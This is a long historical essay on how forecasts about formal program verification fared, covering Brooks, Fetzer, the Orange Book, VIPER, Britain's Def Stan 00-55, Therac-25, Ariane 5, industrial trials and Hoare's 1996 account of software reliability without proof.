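Fred Brooks, who had managed the OS/360 operating system project at IBM, made a more careful forecast in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He predicted that no single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. The essence of software work, in his terms, was working out what a complicated system should do and how its parts fit together. The accidents were tasks such as expressing the design in a programming language. Removing all the accidents would bring a tenfold gain only if they took up at least nine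 tenths of the effort, and he doubted that they did.

Brooks thought verification was a powerful idea and expected it to matter for software such as secure operating system kernels. But he did not expect it to save labor, because proofs took so much work. Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and he thought getting the specification right was the hardest part of the job.

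Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software in Switzerland, had already put numbers on this in one of the 1979 letters. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 percent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs, and only 17 percent of that time on emergency fixes and routine debugging. So if proof had eliminated all debugging of programs already in use, it would have saved them about 8 percent of their hours. Even on Hoare's figure of two thirds for new projects, proof that took no effort would make programmers only about three times as productive, well short of ten.

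The best reply to Brooks is that people improve a specification by formalizing it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing a formal model forces people to reason explicitly about behavior and assumptions, which uncovers bugs before anyone attempts a full proof. Verification therefore helps with some of what Brooks called the essence, though nobody has shown that it helps tenfold. His forecast specified a size and a deadline, and verification had not produced a tenfold gain by 1996. It was the best forecast of the period, and its argument was sound. He was also right about kernels, since one of the first large verified systems was seL4, an operating system kernel.

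### Fetzer and the physical machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, also in *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that verifiers were using one word for both algorithms and running programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, and nobody can establish by logic alone how a physical thing will behave. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory.

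The division program from the first section shows what he meant. Its proof relies on the command r := r − y reducing r by exactly y. This is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a particular chip it is an empirical claim. Experiments can support that claim but never prove it, and it may be false if the chip is faulty or overheated.

Fetzer was right about this, but verifiers already knew it. Hoare had expressed a similar reservation in 1969, and Maurer had pointed out in his letter that a proof about a program in a high-level language is incomplete until somebody also proves the machine code correct in its actual environment. Angry verification researchers wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer had misrepresented their aims.

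His argument also applies to every other use of mathematics in engineering, since a calculation about a bridge is a proof about a model of the bridge. Testing has a similar limit, because a test shows what one machine did on one day, and the tester has to assume that other machines will do the same. But testing exercises the real compiler and chip, so it can reveal faults in the parts that a proof assumes are correct.

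Verification researchers have responded by reducing how much people must take on trust. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes recent work that proves properties of the compiled program instead of the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. People must still trust the mathematical models of the processor and operating system. Fetzer was therefore right that verification cannot give absolute guarantees, but his claim gives no reason to expect verified programs to fail as often as unverified ones.

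### How the predictions of 1979 fared

De Millo and colleagues argued against automatic verifiers using results about the length of formal proofs. One result implied that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of protons. Maurer replied that this was like refusing ever to prove that a program stops because no method can do so for all programs. People need proofs only about the programs they write, which are rarely the worst cases.

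The prediction still held for a long time. Tools came to check narrow properties automatically, but people still constructed most proofs of full functional correctness by hand, with machine assistance. Limited computing power was part of the difficulty. A commenter on Hacker News who wrote a verifier in the late 1970s recalls that its solver handled more than 90 percent of the verification conditions. The harder ones went to a separate theorem prover, which took about 45 minutes to build up basic number theory and now takes about a second.

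Helwer (2026) reports in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* that by August 2026, people who had formally specified a system could pay a company for a decent chance of receiving an automatically generated proof. "Out of the question" was a good description of the four decades after the forecast, but it is now wrong. The argument from worst cases was never a good reason for the claim.

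The claim of "basic impossibility" is false, because seL4 and the C compiler CompCert are practical software with machine-checked proofs. The weaker claim, that verification of large systems would be rare, has held up much better. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, had "mixed feeling" about the old paper but approvingly quoted the computer scientist Harry Lewis's description of formal verification of large software systems as "still a rarity". Bowen (2025) likewise describes formal methods as little used in practice outside safety and security. De Millo and colleagues had also observed that nobody had ever verified a Cobol system that prints real checks, and sensibly inferred from that base rate that there were unlikely to be many soon. Maurer had offered to prove a two-page check-writing program for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective.

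The prediction that a tiny change to a program would require a whole new proof was wrong when they made it, even though such a change can have huge effects on the program's behavior. Suppose somebody changes the last line of the division program from q := 1 + q to q := 2 + q. The arguments that the invariant holds at the start and that it gives the right answer at the end are unaffected. Only the step about a single pass through the loop fails, which points to the faulty line. If a change is harmless, a programmer repairs the affected step and keeps the rest of the proof.

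Larger programs work the same way, because Hoare's rules let programmers prove each subroutine separately. Maurer wrote in his letter that a main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and that most of them remain valid when one subroutine changes. Changes to a specification or a widely shared invariant take more work, and in those cases the critics' concern about maintaining proofs was valid.

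De Millo and colleagues were mostly right that nobody would read the proofs. Keles mentions a single verification project for which the AI system Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, which no one will read. But a community did form. They had written that a verifier would study somebody else's proof only to "use or borrow or swipe something from it", and users of proof assistants do that. These users share libraries of lemmas, and Keles notes that other researchers have built verified systems on top of seL4 and CompCert.

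Some mathematicians have also turned to formal proof. Thomas Hales did so after referees could not fully vouch for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres. Lipton contrasts this with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the same problem in eight dimensions, which other mathematicians understood within days and extended within a week. Lipton thinks a great proof explains something and leads to further results. That is a good account of what mathematicians value, but aircraft passengers need the software to be correct whether or not its proof is illuminating.

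A small checker therefore replaces the reader who looks for gaps in the deduction, as Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* about proofs written by AI. People still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one. Keles argues that researchers used to do this for each other, because they staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile and others reviewed their work, and that the number of machine-written proofs is overwhelming that system. The argument about social processes still holds, but only for specifications.

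Some software has long and changeable specifications, but a good deal of it does not. Joshua Turner, one of the 1979 correspondents, argued that a machine-readable specification must be about as long as the program, because it is really another program. But a specification can state a result without giving a method for reaching it. A file compression program may be very intricate, but a large part of its specification is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In the Hacker News discussion, an engineer reports floating-point hardware with one to three pages of specification for 30,000 lines of design. No comparably short specification exists for a payroll system or a user interface. Keles, who is enthusiastic about verification, doubts that a user interface has any single notion of correctness to prove.

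The related complaint about independence is weaker. A program and its specification express the same requirement in different forms, so a proof will miss a mistake only if both contain it. This can happen, and may have happened with Naur's missing last word, but it is less likely than a mistake in the program alone.

Gavran (2026) revisited the paper in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* because AI coding agents had revived interest in verification. According to Aktagon's summary of the post, which has the same title, his verdicts on automation and specifications are similar to these. He rejects the fear that a "VERIFIED" message would make engineers careless. He thinks the critics' strongest argument was that reliability also depends on economic trade-offs, reuse, peer review and several layers of defence.

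De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded in 1979 that verification could not affect anyone's confidence in a program, but the objective evidence they asked for eventually arrived. One of Lipton's readers reminded him of a team that spent about six processor-years testing the CompCert compiler with randomly generated programs. By early 2011 the team could find no errors in CompCert's verified part, though it had found bugs in every other compiler it tried.

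### Whether the paper cut off the money

People often say that the paper harmed program verification as well as predicting its failure. In June 2021 De Millo and Lipton discussed it online, with Lewis as moderator. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) lists several points from the discussion, including that funding for verification fell and that students were discouraged from entering the field. One verification researcher commented under the post that the paper had caused many people to lose their jobs. The blogger agreed that it might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, with people giving up on the problem because De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had said it was hopeless.

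If so, the paper deserves less credit for predicting slow progress. But testing the claim would require budgets, or counts of grants or doctoral students, from before and after 1979, and neither the post nor the comments give any. Participants in the discussion also had little reason to dispute the claim, since it made the paper look influential and its targets look unfairly treated. However, De Millo said that he had looked through a large set of papers in the field and that very few mentioned his. From 1983, the US Department of Defense reserved its highest security rating for systems with formally verified designs.

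Sponsors had other reasons to lose interest. By 1979 McCarthy had been promising practical results for eighteen years, Dijkstra's deadline was about to pass, and a proof of two pages of Cobol cost $10,000. The paper may well have made it easier for a doubtful sponsor to say no, but nobody has shown that it did more than that.

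## 1983–2005: the expectation that regulation and accidents would force adoption

Brooks doubted that proof would save labor, and Maurer admitted that his offer to prove a Cobol program was not cost-effective. Some advocates therefore expected demand to come from outside the ordinary software market, either because governments would refuse to buy unproved systems or because a disaster would frighten people into using proof. Proof could then be adopted even if it was no cheaper than debugging, as long as a customer or regulator had a strong enough reason to pay for it.

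In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year because no existing computer could safely hold secrets while people without clearance were using it. The panel barely mentioned the commercial computer industry, as Lipner (2015) points out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. It assumed that the government would announce what it wanted and that suppliers would build it. In 1980 Stephen Walker, who directed this work at the Office of the Secretary of Defense, said that widespread trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on anything else. Others expected accidents to force adoption, though Hoare later remarked that the expected accident never changed practice.

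### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. A center within the National Security Agency would examine commercial products and place each in one of seven classes, from D (minimal protection) up to A1. According to Lipner, the center expected manufacturers to start at C2, move on to B1, which its staff nicknamed "training wheels", and then do the real work at B2 and above because customers would want it.

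Systems in the higher classes had to enforce a policy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had modeled mathematically. Every user, program and file has a security level, and a program may not read a file above its own level or write to a file below it. The second rule stops a program running for a top-secret user from copying secrets into an unclassified file. For class A1, the manufacturer had to specify the system's design formally and show, with the help of approved verification software, that the specification obeyed the model.

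This proof covered only the design. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, explain why the Orange Book did not also require proof of the code. One of the few early projects to finish had verified just over 4,000 lines, with each trained specialist verifying two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 specialists. The security kernel that the computer manufacturer DEC later wrote for its VAX machines had almost 50,000 statements, which would have taken one specialist roughly 40 to 110 years at that rate. Early drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2 for verified code, but the published version reduced this to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1.

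Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called design proof without code proof a "travesty", and thought it especially dangerous when different teams wrote the specification and the code. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design. Neumann was right about where to start, but early projects bore out Boyer and Moore's worry. At the System Development Corporation, programmers could not understand the formal specifications. The company then gave the job to mathematicians, who fell behind the programmers and ended up deriving the specification from the finished code. Its later Blacker project, which built devices to secure a defense network, did better by training each group in the other's methods and having the proof team review the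 code. Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

Few other systems got that far. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of which covered new versions of the same product.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control access to their own files | 33 |
| B1 | Files carry security labels, and the system enforces the rules on them | 28 |
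| B2 and B3 | A formal model of the security policy, and a more rigorous design | 11 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design against the model | 4 |

Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Honeywell considered a successor, but its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so the company stopped the formal work. DEC conceived its VAX kernel in 1981, began full field tests in late 1989 and cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible for the cancellation, blamed a lack of buyers. He had an interest in that explanation, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but SCOMP's sales support his judgement.

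MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so a secure product was expensive and out of date when it arrived. Customers bought newer, cheaper systems instead, and the small market kept prices high. Government agencies did the same, issuing requests for bids with strong security requirements and then waiving or weakening them. Export controls cut off foreign buyers. Schaefer, a contributor to the Orange Book, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers, and by 1990 users were moving to networks.

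The government's support also hampered the verification tools. Their developers had to convert them to run on Multics, the center's time-sharing system, while everyone else was moving to individual machines. Once the center endorsed a tool, export controls applied to it. Walker complained that the officials who should have been promoting these technologies were killing them.

An A1 proof also left out some ways of leaking secrets. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified program can both read the same unclassified file, and the system blocks changes to a file while anyone is reading it. The top-secret program can send a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone. The unclassified program receives each bit by trying to write to the file and seeing whether the system lets it. Neither program breaks the Bell–LaPadula rules. This is a covert channel, and designers found that they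 could slow such channels down but never remove them all.

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory criticized the model itself in 1985. He described a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. Nobody can read a file above their own level, because everything is at the same level, and McLean claimed that the model's central theorem held for this plainly insecure system. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, but it is the same kind of problem as the useless division program that met a weak specification. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, compared formal assurance to a drug-sniffing dog, because both find only what they look for.

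### VIPER

Britain's Ministry of Defence first tried to supply formally verified hardware. Researchers at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern designed VIPER, a simple 32-bit microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people. In 1987 two of them wrote that formal methods had served "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". An advertisement the next year called VIPER the first commercially available microprocessor with such a proof. In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that critical defence equipment was expected to use VIPER "from the early 1990s onwards" (Hansard, 1988).

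NASA then commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that specialised in verification. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) explain that the designers had described the chip at four levels. The top level specified what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The major-state level divided an instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory. The block level described the main circuits, and the gate level was the design that manufacturers would build. A complete proof had to connect the top level to the gate level.

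- **Top level to major states.** One of the designers had proved this link by hand. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then found errors in the major-state description that invalidated the proof. For example, the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one the chip had just fetched. She corrected the description and completed a machine-checked proof, which took six months and more than a million elementary steps. But nobody connected the major states to the block level, so this proof played no part in the final argument.
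- **Top level to blocks.** Cohn tried to prove this link directly. She worked out what the circuits would compute for every type of instruction but did not finish proving that the results matched the specification. Addition, subtraction and comparison were among the unfinished cases.
- **Blocks to gates.** The designers relied on simulation. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test can stand for two. They ran more than 6,000 test patterns built on this principle but never proved that the patterns covered every case. Because the method could not cope with 32-bit arithmetic, they tested the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

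The top-level specification also left out what happens when the chip resets or memory fails to respond, although the chip's safety depended on such features. It defined addition as an operation on strings of bits and never established that this operation adds signed numbers correctly, so a programmer could not use the specification to prove that a VIPER program computed the sum of two integers.

Brock and Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER. Hunt had verified a rival processor, and their report repeatedly compares VIPER unfavorably with that processor's successor, the FM8502. But Cohn had already warned against describing the block model as verified, and John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword that the proof was incomplete. Kershaw also cited Fetzer's argument that nobody can prove a physical device correct. That is true, but it does not excuse the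 missing links in the proof, which were between mathematical descriptions. *VIPER project*, a summary in NASA's archive, identifies the time and effort formal methods require as the most obvious lesson, and traces most of the problems to the interfaces between different formal languages.

The dispute soon led to legal action. The ministry had licensed a small company, Charter Technologies, to market VIPER from January 1988. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded a *Computer Weekly* article reporting that Teknis, an Australian company using the chip in an A$12 million railway signalling project, was threatening to sue both the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until mid-1989, while the ministry said the matter was one of "interpretation of the words". Charter then sued the ministry, but went into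 liquidation in 1991 before the case came to trial.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof" in the controversy. The two sides did disagree about this, since the designers would accept exhaustive simulation and Brock and Hunt wanted a single formal theory throughout. But the work was unfinished even by the designers' standard, because nobody had shown that the simulation was exhaustive.

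In May 1991, another defence minister told Parliament that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design and that it was the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). He also said that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used it. The 1988 forecast was not coming true, even though the design may well have been correct.

### Britain's defence standard

While defending VIPER, the ministry was preparing rules for software. In April 1989 it had not decided how far to make formal methods compulsory and was leaving the question to consultation (Hansard 1989). *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the resulting standards as a forum for the fears and hopes of people working on safety-critical software in Britain. In *Formal Methods*, Barroca and McDermid joked that each side of the debate made extreme claims, or at least was accused of it by its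 opponents.

The ministry issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 on 5 April 1991. It covered all safety-critical software in defence equipment, and the tools for developing that software if a hazard analysis showed they were critical. It called for a formal specification, formal proof at several stages of development, and extensive testing. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, wrote that the standard "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential part of British industry. On paper, the standard went further than the Orange Book because it covered code as well as design.

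The UK Ministry of Defence published Defence Standard 00-55 as an interim standard, and it bound only contractors whose contracts invoked it. The first project that tried to meet all its requirements was SHOLIS, a shipboard system that advises crews on whether helicopters can safely land and take off. SHOLIS gave researchers a rare chance to compare the cost of proof and testing on the same software.

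### Therac-25 and Ariane 5

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Its manufacturer had replaced hardware safeguards used in earlier models with software. One fault was in a setup routine, where the program added 1 to a counter on every pass and skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. The counter occupied one byte, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine could fire with its parts in the wrong position.

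The manufacturer fixed this fault by setting the variable to a constant instead of increasing it. After pressure from American and Canadian regulators, it also added independent hardware to shut off the beam, corrected other software faults and did more testing. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the main investigation in 1993, recommended formal analysis of software alongside extensive testing. The regulators did not require proof, which was reasonable because hardware that cuts off an excessive dose protects patients even from faults nobody has thought of, including faults in a specification.

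Europe's Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, was still running a calculation that served no purpose after liftoff. The calculation converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The main and backup units both shut down because they were running the same program.

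The engineers knew that seven conversions could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, after concluding that those values would stay within range. In the terms of a Hoare triple, their argument had a precondition about the rocket's trajectory, which held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. A formal proof would have failed in the same way if the engineers had reused it without checking its precondition, but writing the precondition down would have made the mistake easier to notice.

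The official inquiry recommended more realistic testing with as much real equipment as possible, and a review of all the flight software, including its hidden assumptions about the range of values. It did not call for proof of full functional correctness. The accident did help one kind of formal tool, the static analyser. Researchers at INRIA, the French national computer science institute, used one to look for errors such as failed conversions in Ariane's software, and their work led to a commercial product, PolySpace. The tool checked only a narrow property, so other companies could afford it.

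Both accidents were too small to test the forecast in its strongest form. Haigh, in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, recalls MacKenzie's observation that computer control had so far not killed large numbers of people. But engineers could fix the specific fault behind each accident without adopting a new way of building software. There is little reason to think a larger accident would have led them to choose proof if cheaper remedies were available.

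### The industrial trials

A mandate would have been easier to defend if proof had been a good investment, and several companies measured whether it was. In the best-known case, IBM's Hursley laboratory in England worked with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS, its transaction-processing system, in the mathematical notation Z. The 1989 release contained about 268,000 lines of new or modified code, of which about 37,000 came from Z specifications and designs. IBM estimated that Z had cut the release's development cost by 9 percent. Customers also reported about two and a half times fewer problems in the Z code than in the rest in the first months of use.

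These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. IBM had not assigned modules to the two methods at random, so the Z modules may have been easier or had better programmers. The 9 percent figure relied on an estimate of what the same work would have cost without Z. Kate Finney and Norman Fenton, who reviewed the evidence in the 1990s, concluded that the published data did not support the claims. The project also used Z mainly for specification, so it provides little evidence about proof.

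Between 1980 and 1984, a Danish team wrote a compiler for the programming language Ada. Bjørner and Havelund report that it took 44 person-years, while each competitor spent well over 100. For the compiler's first ten years, correcting errors took less than one person-month a year. The team wrote about 11,000 lines describing Ada and 55,000 lines of requirements, but made no real attempt to prove anything about them. Bjørner helped create the method the team used, and nobody gave a similar team the same task without it for comparison.

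SHOLIS is more informative because its developers both proved and tested the same system. The company Praxis wrote the specification in Z and the program in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada with annotations that tools can check. In 2000, Steve King and three colleagues from Praxis and the University of York published the number of faults that each activity found and the share of the project's effort that it took.

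| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% |
| Proofs about the code | 5% | 4.5% |
| System validation tests | 22% | 9.5% |

Proofs about the specification found as many faults as unit testing with a tenth of the effort. Code proof was about twice as efficient as unit testing but only half as efficient as system tests. The comparison favors earlier activities, because each activity could find only the faults that earlier ones had left, and it counts trivial and dangerous faults equally. The team was also expert, and Praxis sold the tools. Even so, the trial supports Neumann's view that the quickest return comes from checking the design, and it does not support replacing system tests with proof.

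NASA sponsored a trial in which engineers from Rockwell Collins worked with SRI to verify part of the microcode, the lowest level of program, in the AAMP5 avionics processor. Rockwell planted two errors in the microcode as a control, and the verifiers found both, as well as two real errors that were previously unknown. The trial showed that formal verification can find errors in an industrial design, but the team covered only a small part of the instruction set.

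In 1993 Dan Craigen, Susan Gerhart and Ted Ralston published the broadest survey of the period, for American government agencies and Canada's nuclear regulator. They studied 12 industrial projects, including CICS, through questionnaires, interviews and documents, and rated how formal methods had affected things such as cost and quality. They found that industry was using formal methods on systems of significant size, but that the tools were inadequate. They chose projects that had used formal methods and whose staff would discuss them, so they learned little about projects that had given up. They also had no similar projects without formal methods for comparison. The survey is good evidence that industrial use was possible and refutes the claim that formal methods were only for toy programs, but it cannot establish how often they are worthwhile.

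### What outlasted the mandates

The Orange Book changed ordinary products, but only at the lower end of its scale. From 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and most major manufacturers had their operating systems evaluated at that level. Lipner is unsure whether they would have added the same features anyway. No manufacturer began a new system for B2 or above after the emphasis shifted to C2.

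The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. It separated a product's features from its degree of assurance, so a manufacturer could apply formal verification to something small. Bowen notes in *Formal Methods* that standards since the 1990s have mandated formal methods at the highest levels of safety and security. The requirement therefore affects only manufacturers who seek those levels. Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better than others when people began hunting for security flaws in the late 1990s. In 2014 American officials announced that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost. At the time, SCOMP's descendant was the only one of the high-security systems still on sale.

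The British mandate lasted about thirteen years. The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) dropped the interim status and widened the scope from "safety critical" to "safety related" software. It kept formal methods for the most critical software but allowed projects to omit them for less critical software if they justified doing so. At the end of 2004 the ministry replaced it with a new issue of its general safety standard, 00-56, which required contractors to argue that a system was safe but let them choose their evidence. The ministry later revived the number 00-55, and the document history of *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) lists a July 2021 issue on the safety of "programmable elements". The revived standard did not restore the general requirement for proof.

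Both governments' spending built expertise more than it created a market. Jones and Thomas, who both had contact with much of the British work, write that not all the attempts to put it into practice were a complete success. SPARK, begun before 00-55, was one that lasted. It kept customers after the mandate ended because its tools could check narrow properties, such as the absence of run-time errors. Railway and avionics companies also kept using formal methods where these helped them get systems certified.

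## 1996 and 2009: Hoare explains why software became reliable without proof

In March 1996, Hoare told a conference of formal methods researchers that software had become reliable with very little direct help from proof. He had helped to found their field, and he later admitted that he had expected something different. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) described the forecast that had failed and tried to work out why.

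### The collapse that did not come

Hoare wrote that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect that unreliable parts would limit the size of software. By crude estimates, a professionally written program contained one to ten errors per thousand lines when the customer received it. A program of a million lines would therefore have 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any of which could in principle upset the whole system. The argument is similar to Dijkstra's calculation about a program with N components. As programs grew, they should have reached a size at which something was always going wrong.

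Hoare did not name the forecasters or say when they made their predictions. Cook writes in *Software quality* that many people in the 1980s thought programs could not get much bigger without formal proof.

By 1996, telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of software that programmers updated thousands of times a year. Aircraft flew with millions of lines, though not all of it was safety-critical, and compilers and operating systems of similar size had millions of satisfied users. Hoare did not dispute the estimate of errors per thousand lines, but he thought it was a mistake to assume that a program with thousands of errors would be useless.

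A milder forecast, that large software would be hard to finish, would have been more accurate. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes 16 major projects to modernise American air traffic control. In 2005, 11 of them were over budget, costs had grown by more than $5.6 billion, and software was the main reason. Hoare's examples were all systems that worked, so they left out cancelled projects. But he thought that most failed projects had gone wrong at the start, when people were working out what the customer needed, a problem that proving the code would not have fixed.

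### How many people software errors killed

Some forecasters had also warned that software in hospitals, aircraft, weapons and nuclear power stations would kill people. Hoare answered them with a count by MacKenzie, the sociologist who wrote about VIPER. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, software errors explained only about ten. Most of those came from a couple of cases in which cancer patients received the wrong dose of radiation.

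The figure of ten looks too low. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it, and a government investigation attributed the failure to a software error. The National Research Council, citing a later book by MacKenzie, also reports a study of fatal accidents in which bugs caused 3 percent of the failures, whereas ten deaths among several thousand would be well under 1 percent. Hoare may have misreported the count, or the count may have left out the Patriot case. Adding those 28 deaths would still leave the total in the tens.

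The figure is also a minimum. MacKenzie conceded that the data were insufficient, according to yabrielus's (2018) Korean summary of his 1994 article *Computer-related accidental death*. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* reports that no American government agency is responsible for recording fatal accidents that involve software, and that manufacturers and hospitals report perhaps only one in 40 medical-device failures.

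The count covers only errors in the software itself, so it excludes many accidents in which software played a part. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software allowed the pilot to use reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, which indicated that the plane was on the ground. The wheels skidded without turning, so the software kept reverse thrust off, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The program did what its designers had specified, so a proof of the code would have succeeded. The National Research Council considers mistakes about requirements by far the largest class of software problem. The narrow count is therefore more useful for judging how much the world needed proofs of code.

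MacKenzie also suggested that warnings like these can help prevent the disasters they predict, because people who believe that computers are dangerous take more care with them. If so, the forecasters deserve some credit for the low number of deaths, although people avoided disaster without the proof that the forecasters had said was necessary.

### Reviews and tests

Hoare began by explaining that managers had learned to plan and control programming like any other engineering work. The best designers reviewed the specification before anybody wrote code, and Hoare thought that finding even one error at that point would justify all the effort. At each later stage, designers and programmers had to persuade a group of colleagues that their work was right. If they failed, they redid the work and the delivery date moved back by the time lost, so managers learned of trouble early.

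Hoare wanted reviewers to use preconditions and invariants, because errors are easier to find in an argument than in a program. Each line of a formal argument depends on at most two earlier lines, which it cites, whereas a line of code can in principle depend on every other line in the system. He did not insist on formal proofs, because he thought informal reasoning by people fluent in mathematics was remarkably reliable and early tests would catch the misprints it missed.

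Testing's contribution to reliability was harder to explain, because Dijkstra was right about its limits. Hoare found an answer in factory quality control. When an inspector finds a faulty part, a good factory looks for the cause in the production line, so inspecting parts is a way of testing the line. In the same way, a software test can measure the methods and skill of the people who wrote the program.

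Hoare wanted teams to design their tests from the specification before writing any code. They were to design more tests than they had time to run and choose among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers could not write code to pass particular tests. If a program passes the first time, its programmers probably took equal care over the untested parts. Programmers who kept failing were soon moved to easier work, and the most reliable code came from teams that had lasted ten years or more under this testing.

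The inference is sound when a program passes on the first attempt. It is much weaker when programmers repair the program until it passes, a practice Hoare acknowledged was very common. He gave no figures for how often programmers lost difficult work, or for how much reliability improved when they did.

### Frequent errors and rare ones

Hoare compared fixing errors one at a time to swatting the mosquitoes that bite instead of draining the swamp where they breed. Swatting fails against mosquitoes, but fixing errors this way seems to work on programs, because the rate at which people discover new errors soon drops. He suggested that some errors cause failures immediately, so programmers find and remove them, while the far more numerous others hardly ever cause failures.

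This is plausible because people use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways. A programmer's first tests remove typing mistakes and misunderstandings of the language, which usually show up the first time a line runs. Repeating old tests and running the customers' existing work then exposes most errors on the common paths. After that, customers report new errors at a low and almost constant rate, and often find it easier to work around an error than to report it.

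Hoare made a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If users find 100 new errors a year, and a typical error occurs only once in 5,000 years, then about half a million remain (100 × 5,000). Fixing every error that users find, at 100 a year, would cut the error rate by 20 percent after 1,000 years. (The exact figure is 18 percent, because users find fewer errors as errors become scarcer.) Even this assumes that no repair introduces a new error. Hoare concluded that after a certain stage both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving such errors alone.

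Half a million errors is possible, since a system of 50 million lines with ten errors per thousand lines would have that many. But Hoare's arithmetic works only if the 5,000 years covers all the system's users together. If an error instead recurs once in 5,000 years on any one machine, and 1,000 machines are running, it recurs somewhere every five years. In that case, 100 discoveries a year imply only 500 errors, and programmers could cut the rate by nearly a fifth in a single year.

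Hoare called his extrapolation crude and asked whether anybody had observed his two populations of errors in practice. Some evidence already existed in Adams's analysis of the history of errors in IBM's mainframe operating systems. *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) offered a mathematical explanation of the pattern.

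A single error that affects a fraction E of tests survives t random tests with a probability of about e^(−Et), which eventually falls very fast. But in a large system the chance that test number t fails falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Brady and colleagues showed that this happens when a program contains many errors of widely differing frequency. After 1,000 hours of testing and repair, the remaining failures come largely from errors that appear about once in 1,000 hours, because those that appear every ten hours have been fixed and most of those that appear every 100,000 hours are still hidden. As testing continues, rarer errors become the main source of failures.

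This supports the gist of Hoare's conjecture, but the formula doesn't divide errors into two distinct kinds. It implies about as many errors that each appear once every 100 to 1,000 hours as errors that each appear once every 1,000 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in testing therefore removes about the same number of errors, which is why debugging goes well at first and then seems to stall. The formula is also less discouraging than Hoare's 1,000 years, since testers can cut the failure rate by 20 percent by increasing total testing time by 25 percent.

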